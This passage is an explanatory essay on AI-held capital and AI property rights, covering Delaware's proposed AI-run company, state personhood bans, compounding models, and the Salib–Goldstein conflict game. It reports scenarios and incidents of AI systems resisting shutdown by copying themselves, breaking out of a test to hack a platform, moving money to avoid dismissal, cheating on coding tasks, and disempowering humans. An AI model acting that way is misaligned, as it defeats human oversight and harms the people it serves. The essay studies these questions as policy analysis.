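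The human owner would appear in a public registry and give an AI manager a digital key. The manager could then issue limited permissions to other AI systems, for example allowing one to read network settings and another to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check each permission against the registry. Anything an AI system did with a valid permission would count as the A-corp's own act, and a court could take the A-corp's assets to compensate a victim.

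Arbel and colleagues argue that this would give AI managers a reason to obey the law, whether or not they have feelings. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and an A-corp that paid heavy damages would have less of both. But the threat of damages works only if the AI managers expect to use some of the assets for their own goals. Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner might take everything as dividends and close the company. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to pay its AI managers a kind of salary by letting them spend part of the assets as they choose. The AI managers would then hold capital, but only with the owner's permission.

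No state has created A-corps. Delaware's proposed "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, comes closest. An AI agent would manage the company's daily affairs and direct its property, while a single member would own it and keep it adequately funded. The member wouldn't owe the AIC's debts unless the member underfunded the company or used it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would confine AICs to a supervised 30-month trial. Applicants would have to be Delaware entities, not individuals, and swear that they can terminate the agent. A human could therefore own an AIC only through another entity.

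In September 2026, WHYY's *Not putting brakes on* reported that lawmakers expected to consider the draft in January 2027. The draft would let an AIC pursue any lawful purpose except banking, for profit or not. Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that the state had no overall plan for dealing with the harm such companies might cause.

Funding requirements may not help much. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create (abstract reproduced in Solum 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*). An owner can therefore split a business into many entities with little money in each. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and funding costs to discourage this. If Zucca is right, owners would take out the profits and leave victims with the losses. That is a serious problem, but it is nearly the opposite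 of an AI-run company keeping its income.

### State laws against AI personhood

Several US states have passed laws to stop AI systems from becoming legal persons. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). These laws prevent government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Tennessee joined them in April 2026. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, the word "person" in Tennessee's code now excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and every other type of machine. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law, and the case was still pending in June.

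Other bills have moved more slowly. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the last step listed in Legilist's *HB 3546* is its placement on the calendar for floor debate on 21 April. Ohio's bill was in committee in June, according to the tracker Ungovr. Missouri, South Carolina and Washington also had bills pending that month, and a Kentucky legislator has requested one for 2027.

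Sponsors of laws against AI personhood mostly worry about blame. Evans (2025) writes in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* that Ohio's bill would in effect rule out "the AI did it" as a legal defence. The enacted laws make it very hard for an AI system to own property in its own name, but they do little about companies that AI systems run, because a company is a legal person whoever makes its decisions. The gap is clearest in Tennessee, which excludes software from its definition of a person but recognises organisations that people run through software. Ohio's bill would go further and bar AI systems from acting as managers as well as from owning property.

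### Relative disempowerment and the dual economy

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people stay rich, and may get richer, while AI systems direct a growing share of spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, so consumer demand currently guides most production. As AI systems command more resources, producers would increasingly serve them instead. Nearly all economic activity might eventually go into AI operations, such as vast computing centres working on problems that no human understands or cares about. GDP would keep growing, and people might not notice much wrong.

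Kulveit and colleagues also describe "absolute disempowerment", in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. A person whose income doubles can afford less food and housing if the prices of both triple.

Growiec and colleagues describe a dual economy, a more formal version of relative disempowerment, in which AI systems respect human property but build up their own. Like Restrepo, they expect hardware to earn almost all income eventually, so AI systems that controlled only the income from AI services would have to buy chips and robots to keep a large share. They also warn that two economies on one planet might fight over energy, land and minerals.

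Growiec and colleagues don't model how much humans and AI-driven institutions save, although the decline of the human share depends on it. Human owners could use the same AI systems to manage their capital and earn the same return. The human share would then shrink only if people reinvested less of that return than the institutions did.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, by Critch and Tsimerman (2025), includes a story in which robots become legal persons, pledge their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. The robots also become the world's main consumers, and solar panels eventually replace human food production. The story illustrates how the human share of output could fall even when AI systems have a charitable purpose. Critch and Tsimerman present it as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast.

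### How fast AI-held capital could grow

Suppose that the world's capital is 100 and AI-driven institutions control 1 of it. All capital earns 10 per cent a year. The institutions reinvest 95 per cent of their return, so their capital grows by 9.5 per cent a year. People reinvest 20 per cent and spend the rest, so theirs grows by 2 per cent. The number of years until the two stocks are equal is

$$n = \frac{\ln(99/1)}{\ln(1.095)-\ln(1.02)} \approx 65$$

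| Year | AI-held capital | Human-held capital | AI share | Human spending from capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% | 8 |
| 30 | 15 | 179 | 8% | 14 |
| 65 | 365 | 359 | 50% | 29 |
| 100 | 8,738 | 717 | 92% | 57 |

People spend seven times as much in year 100 as at the start, although their share of capital has dropped from 99 per cent to 8 per cent. If the two sides bid for a fixed supply of land in proportion to their wealth, people would get only 8 per cent of it.

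The AI share grows slowly at first and is still below 10 per cent almost halfway to the crossing point. Governments therefore have decades to respond but few obvious reasons to do so. Changing one assumption at a time moves the crossing date a great deal.

| Changed assumption | Years until the stocks are equal |
|---|---|
| None | 65 |
| AI-held capital starts at 0.1% | 97 |
| AI-held capital starts at 10% | 31 |
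| All capital earns 5% | 126 |
| All capital earns 20% | 34 |
| AI-held capital earns 5%, human-held capital 10% | 173 |
| AI-driven institutions reinvest 50% | 159 |
| AI-driven institutions reinvest 20% | Never |
| People reinvest 50% | 110 |
| People reinvest 80% | 333 |

The starting share is the most doubtful assumption. World wealth runs to hundreds of trillions of dollars, so 1 per cent is several trillion, far more than any charitable foundation holds. A single fund with $1 billion in a world with $500 trillion would need about 185 years to catch up under the original assumptions. AI-held capital would therefore have to start with people handing over control of existing wealth, and compounding would matter mainly afterwards.

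The example also leaves out wages and taxes. Saving from wages would add to human-held capital, though by less as labour's share fell, and a tax on AI-held capital would work much like a lower reinvestment rate.

### Dividends, competition and revocation

Owners who can demand dividends can stop the process. If AI-driven institutions paid out 80 per cent of their return and people spent it, AI-held and human-held capital would both grow by 2 per cent a year and the AI share would stay at 1 per cent. Large US companies have typically returned more than half of their profits to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. A listed company that hoarded its profits would sell for less than its assets were worth, and a buyer could profit by taking control and paying the cash out. AI-held capital is therefore unlikely to build up in ordinary companies while their shares carry votes. Nobody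 can take over a foundation or a company with no human members in this way, but someone first has to give it the money.

Competition is a weaker safeguard. If rivals drive down the return on all capital, both stocks grow more slowly, which delays the crossing but does not prevent it. If only AI-held capital earns less, it still grows faster than human-held capital unless the AI-run companies perform so badly that their return falls to 2.1 per cent or lower. At 2.1 per cent, reinvesting 95 per cent of the return only matches the 2 per cent growth of human-held capital.

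People could also take back control from AI systems. If each year they recovered 2 per cent of AI-held capital and kept it invested as their own, the AI share would level off at about 73 per cent. Recovering 3.75 per cent a year would cap it at half, and recovering 7.5 per cent or more would eventually reduce it to zero. A modest but steady rate of recovery therefore makes a large difference, even if most attempts fail.

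People's ability to dismiss an AI manager depends on more than their legal right to do so. Delaware's draft bill requires an applicant to be able to shut down its agent, but in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state's AI sandbox subcommittee, told WHYY that such incidents concern sealed computing environments, while Delaware's trial is a set of legal rules. He is right, but the legal power to dismiss an AI manager is of little use if the manager can copy itself or move the money first.

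Even a cooperative AI manager might be hard to replace. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that AI will soon take over. A logistics company that had let AI run its routes and purchasing for twenty years could legally switch the system off, but it would have few employees who knew how to do the work and would lose customers while it trained others.

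## Arguments for and against letting AI systems own property

AI systems could accumulate capital without anyone deciding that they should. Some writers want governments to allow this openly, by giving advanced AI systems a legal right to own property and keep what they earn. They variously argue that this right would make violent conflict with AIs less likely, raise output, or give AIs a reason to protect everybody's property, or that AIs may deserve it. These arguments start from different premises and would justify very different AI shares of output, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest. They all concern future systems that pursue their own goals over long periods.

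### Trade as an alternative to conflict

Under current law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this could lead to war between humans and AI systems once the systems are about as capable as people. If a system's goals differ from its owner's, the owner loses money by leaving it as it is and will shut it down or retrain it. A system that can foresee this has a reason to resist, for example by copying itself to other computers. The police and the courts would take the owner's side, so the system would face opposition from nearly everyone. Each side therefore does best by permanently disabling the other first, since an opponent that is only partly disabled could retaliate.

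Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs", who can each attack or ignore the other. The table lists the AIs' payoff first and the humans' second, in arbitrary units.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. If humans leave them alone, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. AIs do better by attacking in either case, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

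A peace treaty wouldn't help, because no court would remain to punish whoever broke it. Threatening the AIs with punishment wouldn't help either, since they already expect humans to shut them down. Salib and Goldstein also consider a bare right not to be deleted. If this right improved the treatment of AIs enough that their payoff from obeying was 1,500, while humans got 3,500 by making them work, the AIs would rather obey than fight. But the AIs need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. No such right could therefore prevent conflict unless there were more than 4,000 to divide.

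Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary trade as the solution. A company might give an AI some computing time to use as it likes, in exchange for the design of a vaccine. Courts can enforce a bargain of this size because they would still exist after someone broke it. The AI would need the right to make contracts, own what it receives, and sue anyone who harms it. In the model, each completed trade gives each side a payoff of 3, far less than the 5,000 a side could get by attacking. But the two sides can trade again the next day, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has more than it could have got by attacking.

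In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked Salib whether reputation could support this trade without any new rights. Salib replied that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. He added that under current law an owner could empty an AI's digital wallet at any time, because the coins would already belong to the owner.

The figure of 1,667 trades is easy to misread because, in the model, an attacker's total is 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if it lost everything it had earned from trading. An AI that kept its earlier gains would compare the 5,000 with the trades still to come, so a long history of trade wouldn't deter it. Peace therefore requires both sides to keep expecting plenty of future trade.

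Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and write that it would generally just mean more trades were necessary. This is true only up to a point. If each trade is worth a fraction $d$ less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth $3/d$, so peace pays only if

$$\frac{3}{d} > 5000, \quad\text{or}\quad d < 0.0006$$

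This allows a discount of about 20 per cent a year with one trade a day, but only about 3 per cent with one trade a week. At higher rates, no number of trades is enough. The same formula applies if $d$ is the chance that each trade will be the last, for instance because humans may soon have nothing left to sell.

Even when both sides would gain from trade, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack as well. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, while humans could still force AIs to work without pay. Giving up that advantage would show that humans meant to cooperate. As evidence that trade promotes peace, they note that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian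 shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither case involved a group whose work the other side no longer needed.

Peace also doesn't guarantee humans a large share. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so it prefers any peaceful deal that gives it more. If the AIs had a 90 per cent chance of winning, they could expect 72 per cent and humans 8 per cent. A peace that left humans with 10 per cent of resources would give both sides more than they could expect from war.

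### Whether AIs would need human workers

AIs could buy land and minerals from people, but only until people had sold them all. After that, the safety argument works only if AIs want human labour. Salib and Goldstein think AIs might want it even if they become better than people at every job, because of comparative advantage. They give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She is better off hiring an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

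An AI can copy itself, so unlike the lawyer, it wouldn't be short of time, but it might be short of computer chips. For example, an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers could send robots to maintain its servers, but controlling them would use computing power that could be finding primes. Human technicians wouldn't use that computing power, so the AI might hire them and pay them in vaccine formulas. This resembles Restrepo's result that a worker is worth the computing power she saves.

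The argument fails if the AI is short of something people also need to live. An AI that was short of energy would do better to maintain its own servers, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. They hope that a powerful AI would instead build fusion reactors, making chips the scarce resource again. But chips need electricity, and data centres and power stations need land, so an AI that always wanted more chips would probably keep wanting more electricity and land.

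Rights could also make AIs more dangerous by helping them save up for a war. Salib and Goldstein think rights make little difference to an AI that humans can easily control, or to one that could defeat humanity at almost no cost. But an AI between these extremes, which might win a war but would suffer from it, could use its earnings to become unbeatable. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. These could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence, and might require them to report how they use their computing power. Salib and Goldstein also raise the idea of an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced chips, which would hurt AIs more than people.

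They conclude that rights are still worth the risk, because in their model an AI without rights will almost certainly attack, so at worst rights only delay the war. This conclusion depends on the payoffs they chose, and they acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game. If companies can in practice keep capable AIs under control, a world without AI rights is much safer than the model implies, and giving AIs their own money could create a new danger.

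### Whether AIs would produce more if they were paid

Salib and Goldstein later argued that letting AIs own property would increase economic growth, and Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* gives a short version of the argument. They compare AIs that companies own to serfs and slaves, who had little reason to work hard or invent anything because someone else took the proceeds. Owners also put workers in the wrong jobs. OpenAI, for example, might not let its best model do research for its competitor Anthropic, even if the model would produce more there. AIs that could earn wages would have a reason to work well and to move to the most valuable jobs. They would also have money to lose if they broke a contract or harmed someone.

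The historical evidence includes research on Russia, where the end of serfdom raised industrial output by 39 to 86 per cent and total output by nearly 18 per cent. But AI companies, unlike landlords, can try to train their workers to have particular goals, and a model whose goal is to do its job well doesn't need a wage. Salib and Goldstein answer that nobody yet knows how to reliably train models to have such goals, and that today's models already adjust their work to suit their own goals. They also doubt that surveillance and punishment could replace wages. If they are right, the gain from paying AIs would still shrink as training improved. Companies can also solve much of the problem of workers being in the wrong jobs without paying the AIs, by renting their models to the highest bidder.

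The higher output has to make up for what the AIs take. If output is $G$ times what it would have been without AI rights, and AIs consume a fraction $s$ of it, humans come out ahead when

$$(1-s)\,G > 1$$

Salib and Goldstein use the example of AIs that end up consuming half of all resources. Output would then have to more than double for humans to be better off. A one-off gain of 18 per cent, as in Russia, would compensate humans only if AIs took less than about 15 per cent of output. The argument therefore relies on a lasting increase in the growth rate. If rights raised annual growth from 5 to 7 per cent and AIs took half of output from the start, humans would be worse off for about 37 years and better off afterwards.

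Salib and Goldstein suggest that governments tax AIs, which could get money to humans sooner. They also want developers to receive part of their AIs' earnings, since otherwise nobody would pay to create them. But the tax and the developer's share both reduce the wage that is supposed to motivate the AI, so the argument that letting AIs own property increases growth gets weaker as humans receive more of the money.

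### A shared interest in secure property

*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, describes a possible future in which humans have nothing to sell and live entirely on income from land and shares while AIs do all the work. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs. Salib and Goldstein would expect the AIs in this world to take everything. Assadi thinks they would leave people alone, because robbing one group of owners would make all the others fear they were next. Owners who fear expropriation stop investing, so the AIs would lose the economy their own wealth depended on.

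Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose property is worth about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi believes they refrain mostly because no American's property would be safe afterwards. His example of a state that ignored this danger is Russia after the revolution, when the Bolsheviks took over industry and seized grain from peasants. In another AXRP interview (Filan, *48*), Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, which must account for part of the collapse.

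Filan objected that AIs could distinguish between those who produce something and those who don't, so a rule that allowed the expropriation of idle humans would not threaten working AIs. Assadi replied that AI progress will eventually make today's best AI obsolete too. It will then be living on its savings, like the idle humans, and could lose them under the rule it helped establish. This reply is convincing if new AIs keep replacing old ones, but less so if old AIs can upgrade themselves. Assadi suggested that people might be able to upgrade too, but Filan thought this would be easier for AIs because engineers can inspect and change software far more easily than a brain.

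Assadi adds that property rights would encourage companies to build trustworthy AIs. A company that had to pay its AIs could recover its costs only if they chose to give some of the money back, so it would try to create AIs that wanted to. This is in tension with the main argument, because an AI that willingly hands over most of its income has little property to protect.

The argument also requires that no single AI becomes so powerful that it can ignore everyone else. Assadi puts the chance of a runaway feedback loop, in which AI software rapidly improves itself, at only 5 to 10 per cent. A group of AIs that could coordinate almost perfectly would also be dangerous, since its members could rob humans without fearing each other. Assadi expects coordination between AIs to be good but not perfect, because they will still be able to hide information and break promises. A difference in skill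 isn't enough by itself to cause expropriation. For example, Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't seize his stock.

Tasmania is the hardest historical case for Assadi's argument. In the 19th century, British settlers killed many of the island's Aboriginal people, removed the survivors and took the land. The two societies had no common legal system, and Assadi believes there was no Tasmanian authority for the British to negotiate with. Assadi concludes from this that humans would be in most danger if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs appeared suddenly, and safer if many kinds of AI gradually joined companies and markets alongside people. On this view, letting AIs own property would help to mix the two groups, while refusing would give all AIs a common grievance against humans.

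The Cherokee case is a bigger problem for Assadi's theory than Tasmania. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States and had adopted modern farming, but the government still took their land in the 1830s. Assadi points out that this hurt the United States, because other tribes stopped trusting its promises. But a stronger party may not care enough about such harm to keep its word, or may not notice it in time.

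### Whether property would survive such a shift in power

*On Owning Galaxies*, an essay from the forum LessWrong, rejects the idea that human property would last. Property rights are entries in government databases, and they hold only because someone is strong enough to enforce them. The Spanish could take the Aztecs' gold because they had better weapons. Many AIs might find it useful to respect each other's property, but that agreement wouldn't necessarily include humans. An AI far smarter than people might not need to break the law, since it could persuade them to sign their property away. Even a benevolent AI might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over.

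The blogger Scott Alexander, whom the essay names as a possible holder of the view it attacks, replied that this depends on how the AI turns out. Companies try to make their models follow a written specification, which includes obeying the law. If that keeps working as AIs become superintelligent, he argued, the new economy could grow out of the old one and money could keep its value, partly because nobody would have time to replace it. Another commenter objected that today's models clearly haven't absorbed their specifications, because they still cheat on programming tasks.

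This exchange exposes a problem for Assadi's theory. If AIs reliably obey the law, humans don't need to give them property to protect their own. If AIs don't obey it, human property depends on AIs still needing human owners to feel secure. Assadi's argument matters most between these two cases, where AIs are selfish, numerous and unable to fully trust each other.

A government can take part of an owner's wealth through taxes without seizing all of it. The other 49 US states couldn't seize Alaska without alarming everyone, but they could tax its oil more heavily. *Dos Capital*, a critical response to Trammell and Patel, calls heavy taxes on wealth the "nice" way of not respecting private property. AIs with enough influence over lawmaking could tax humans in the same way, reducing their income a little each year without alarming other owners.

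### Whether AIs would end up owning nearly everything

AIs could also come to own most of the world without taking anything from anyone. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply cited comparative advantage and "cost disease", the shift in spending towards work that people still do, which the weak-links argument also predicts. These effects could keep up human wages but would not stop AIs from accumulating capital. If AIs reinvested more of their income than humans did, their share of capital would approach 100 per cent, as in the example in the previous section.

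To reinvest, however, AIs must earn more than it costs to run them. If anyone can start another copy of an AI, competition between the copies will push their wages down to the cost of the computing they use, leaving nothing to save. Most of the income would then go to the owners of the hardware, who are human at the start. AIs would save much more if the number of copies were limited. Salib and Goldstein would impose such a limit by denying AIs the right to reproduce. This would make AIs safer, but it could also make each of them richer.

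Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, thinks a world mostly owned by AIs wouldn't necessarily be bad. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett made a practical case for giving autonomy to AIs that ask for it, with the aim of eventually granting them many of the rights of adult humans. Barnett has since added a moral case that distinguishes violent from peaceful disempowerment. The peaceful kind is much like Kulveit and colleagues' relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich while their share shrinks. Barnett compares this to the Industrial Revolution, when landed aristocrats lost their dominance but many stayed rich because the new wealth didn't come at their expense.

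The comparison with aristocrats during industrialization is weaker for the many people who own almost nothing. Aristocrats could invest in factories and marry into industrial families, and their land gained value as towns grew. To benefit similarly, humans would need to own assets that AIs wanted. A peaceful decline could therefore be comfortable for shareholders but disastrous for people whose only income came from work.

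### Whether AIs deserve property

Barnett's moral argument compares AIs to children. Parents let their children grow up, make their own choices and become powerful, even if the children turn out to want different things from their parents. Barnett sees no reason to treat an AI with an equally sophisticated mind differently just because it runs on a computer. Barnett also imagines parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them and forcibly rewrite its desires whenever it wants something else. Most people would find this horrifying, but Barnett considers it very similar to how many researchers approach AI alignment.

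The argument depends on AIs having interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. Barnett thinks advanced AIs probably will have interests, and leans towards the view that meaningful preferences are enough, even without pleasure or pain. Many philosophers would require consciousness or the ability to suffer. Salib and Goldstein note that scientists disagree about what produces consciousness. Some theories focus on how information flows through a mind, others on how a physical body relates to the world, and a few theorists think consciousness is an illusion. A computer might be conscious according to the first kind of theory but not the second.

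Present AI systems may have no interests. Assadi wouldn't give property to Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, because an owner should have goals that persist across situations. Barnett has similarly said that the older GPT-4o doesn't act independently enough. Asking a model what it wants doesn't settle whether it has interests, because its developer can train it to demand rights or to say it needs none.

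Denying property to AIs that have interests could wrong an enormous number of beings, while granting it to AIs that have none would divert resources from people to machines that can't benefit from them. Salib and Goldstein avoid the question of whether AIs have interests by basing rights on how AIs behave, since an AI could start a war or be deterred from one even if nobody has proved it conscious. However, their approach supports AI property only as far as it keeps the peace, and gives AIs no claim to a fair share.

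### The copying problem

If AIs do have a moral claim to a share, someone has to decide how to count them. Suppose the world has 8 billion people and 80 billion AI copies, and that each person and each copy has an equal claim. Humans then get

$$\frac{8}{8+80} \approx 9\%$$

of output. With 800 billion copies, they get 1 per cent. Copying software takes minutes, so whoever controls it could change the division of the world's income almost at will. The copies might also produce a lot, but output would have to rise elevenfold before 80 billion of them left the average person no worse off.

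Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that the human share could be smaller still if there were "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Such minds might be cheap to run, think many times faster than people, or feel more intense and lasting pleasure. Anyone who wanted the greatest total well-being would have a reason to give them nearly everything. The philosopher Robert Nozick had used a similar creature, the "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism.

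Using resources more efficiently than a person doesn't always give an AI system a stronger claim to them, because the human share depends on what the division is meant to achieve. Suppose that a copy of an AI system needs only a tenth of the resources a person needs to reach the same level of well-being, and that well-being rises with the square root of resources, so that each extra unit helps less than the last. If resources are divided between one person and one copy to maximize total well-being, the person gets one eleventh. If they are divided to make the two equally well off, the person gets ten elevenths.

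| Aim of the division | Human share with 80 billion copies | Human share with 800 billion copies |
|---|---|---|
| Equal well-being for everyone | 50% | 9% |
| Equal resources for everyone | 9% | 1% |
| Greatest total well-being | 1% | 0.1% |

An egalitarian would give fewer resources to AI systems that turn resources into wellbeing more efficiently than humans do, because they need less. A utilitarian would give these systems more because they benefit more, and would give humans nothing if extra resources never became less useful. Under both views, the human share shrinks as AI systems are copied.

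One solution is to limit copying. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs no right to reproduce without oversight. But AI companies already run huge numbers of copies for business reasons, so a ban on AIs copying themselves wouldn't be enough. Companies would need limits too, and other countries would have to adopt similar ones.

Lawmakers could instead require anyone who creates a copy to provide for it. An AI that copied itself would have to give the copy part of its own property, so the total belonging to AIs would stay the same. A related rule would give each original AI one share, which its copies would have to divide among themselves. If the 80 billion copies came from 1,000 originals, the 1,000 shares would be negligible beside 8 billion human ones. But it would be difficult to decide what counts as an original. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AIs, but suggest that copies with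 identical goals that work together could count as a single actor. After ten years in different jobs, however, two copies might have as little in common as adult twins. And if small changes made a copy a new original, developers could produce originals as easily as copies.

The remaining option is to reserve part of output for humans, however many AIs there are. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99 per cent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing by this compromise, and people could still be extremely rich if digital minds made the economy large enough. The economy would have to be 10,000 times its present size for 0.01 per cent of it to equal today's world output. Below that size, people would have less than they have now, so a guaranteed share would need to start much higher and fall only as the economy grew.

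## Arguments for a human share of output that machines produce

A law that reserves part of machine output for humans takes income from whoever owns the machines, so it needs a justification. Wages are easy to justify because the worker did something that an employer agreed to pay for. People who did none of the work need other arguments, most of which are older than computers. They might appeal to the knowledge that earlier generations left behind, a right to the earth's resources, or their standing as members of a society.

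### What inherited knowledge contributes

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, in *A Basic Income for All*, argued that people in rich countries earn only a small part of their income. Average incomes differ enormously between rich and poor countries, and Simon doubted that laziness explains much of the gap. People in rich countries have better access to "social capital", mostly stored knowledge such as technology and skill in running organisations and governments. Simon estimated that this capital produces about 90 per cent of their income and concluded that it belongs jointly to all members of society.

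Simon thought a flat income tax of 90 per cent would be defensible on moral grounds, but he calculated that 70 per cent would be enough in the United States. Half of the revenue would fund all existing government programmes, and the rest would pay every inhabitant about $8,000 a year in prices from around the year 2000. Taxpayers would keep 30 per cent of their income, three times what Simon thought they had earned.

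Thomas Paine made a similar argument in *Agrarian Justice* in the 1790s. He argued that someone alone on an island can't get rich, so people who accumulate property owe part of it to the society that made their wealth possible. The argument fits AI models unusually well, since developers train them on a large part of everything people have written. Senator Bernie Sanders relies on the same idea in a bill to give the public a stake in AI companies.

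Simon's 90 per cent measures a total contribution, which is what the economy would lose if all inherited knowledge disappeared. But the economy would also lose most of its output if all electricity or all workers disappeared. Suppose an AI model earns $100 million a year and needs both chips and human text. Removing either one would lose the full $100 million, so the two total contributions add up to $200 million, twice what the model earns. Markets instead pay for marginal contributions, or what one more unit adds, and one more novel adds almost nothing to a model trained on millions of books.

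The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids the double counting. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains that it averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. The shares add up to the whole, and a contributor that adds nothing in any order gets nothing. In the example, chips and text each add nothing when they come first and the full $100 million when they come second, so each gets half.

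When there are many authors, their share depends on how quickly extra text loses its value. Suppose a company with a fraction $f$ of the text earns $f^{e}$ of the full $100 million, and that text without the company earns nothing. If the company and the authors join in a random order, the company is equally likely to join at any value of $f$. Its Shapley share is therefore the average of $f^{e}$, which is $1/(1+e)$, and the authors together get $e/(1+e)$.

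| $e$ | Income lost if half the text disappears | Authors' total contribution | Sum of each author's marginal contribution | Authors' Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 100% | 10% | 9% |

So the same text can support a claim to anything from 9 to 100 per cent of the income. If a model would do nearly as well with half the text, the authors' share under either of the last two methods is around a tenth.

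Dividing that share among individual authors is harder still. An exact calculation must value every possible combination of contributors, and 100 contributors can form about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) reduces the computation by grouping similar documents, and finds that simpler rules, such as paying every source equally, give very unfair results. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests taxing activities that are easier to measure instead of tracing each creator's contribution.

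Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, instead estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text again. They assumed that writers produce 30 words a minute, without stopping to think, for $3.85 an hour. Even so, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training run for each of the 64 language models they studied, and 300 times as much for GPT-4. The estimate reflects how much work went into the text, but not how much anyone owes for it. Several companies train on the same text, so if each paid the full cost, the writers would be paid several times over for the same work.

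In practice, most authors get nothing. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) found that only 7 of 24 major data deals paid the original creators. The others paid intermediaries such as Reddit, which was paid for its users' posts. Through their unions, *Le Monde*'s journalists won a 25 per cent share of the newspaper's revenue from such deals. Of the 73 deals in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026), six mention sharing revenue with contributors.

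Most of the people Simon had in mind are dead, so no method of payment could reach them. Their knowledge is also free to use, and a company that uses calculus doesn't take it away from anyone else. Simon would reply that access to social capital is unequal, since it depends heavily on family and nationality. The question then is who should inherit humanity's knowledge. If everyone should, it is hard to see why the claim would stop at a country's border, although Simon deliberately limited his proposal to one country. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) points out that AI's value may depend on workers, users, writers and natural resources in many countries, so the country that taxes an AI company isn't necessarily the only one with a claim.

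### Rent from land and energy

Nobody made the earth, so claims to its value don't depend on who contributed what. Paine's *Agrarian Justice* starts from the premise that the uncultivated earth was common property. Farmers own the improvements they make but not the ground, and therefore owe the community a "ground-rent". Paine wanted to pay everyone, rich or poor, £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50, because he considered the money a right and not charity.

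Paine proposed collecting the money when owners died, by taking a tenth of each estate and more when the heirs were distant relatives. He calculated that England's property, worth £1,300 million, would yield almost £5.7 million a year, or 0.44 per cent of its value. In a country whose wealth is five times its annual output, the same levy would raise about 2 per cent of output.

Left-libertarians have developed Paine's idea into a general theory. Vallentyne's *Left-Libertarianism as a Promising Form of Liberal Egalitarianism* defines it as the view that people fully own themselves, but the value of natural resources belongs to everyone in some egalitarian way. People also own what they make. On this view, a government therefore can't tax an AI company's robots, but it can charge for the land under the company's data centre and the gas that powers it.

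Estimates of how much such a charge could raise vary widely. Vallentyne, in *Libertarianism and the Justice of a Basic Income*, cites an estimate of 15 to 20 per cent of GDP for developed countries. That figure includes the value that public services such as roads and policing add to a location, so the cost of those services must be subtracted first. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to natural resources at about 5 per cent. World output is roughly $14,000 per person, so 5 per cent would pay everyone about $700 a year. A government can't get more by raising the rate, because nobody will hold land that costs more in tax than it earns.

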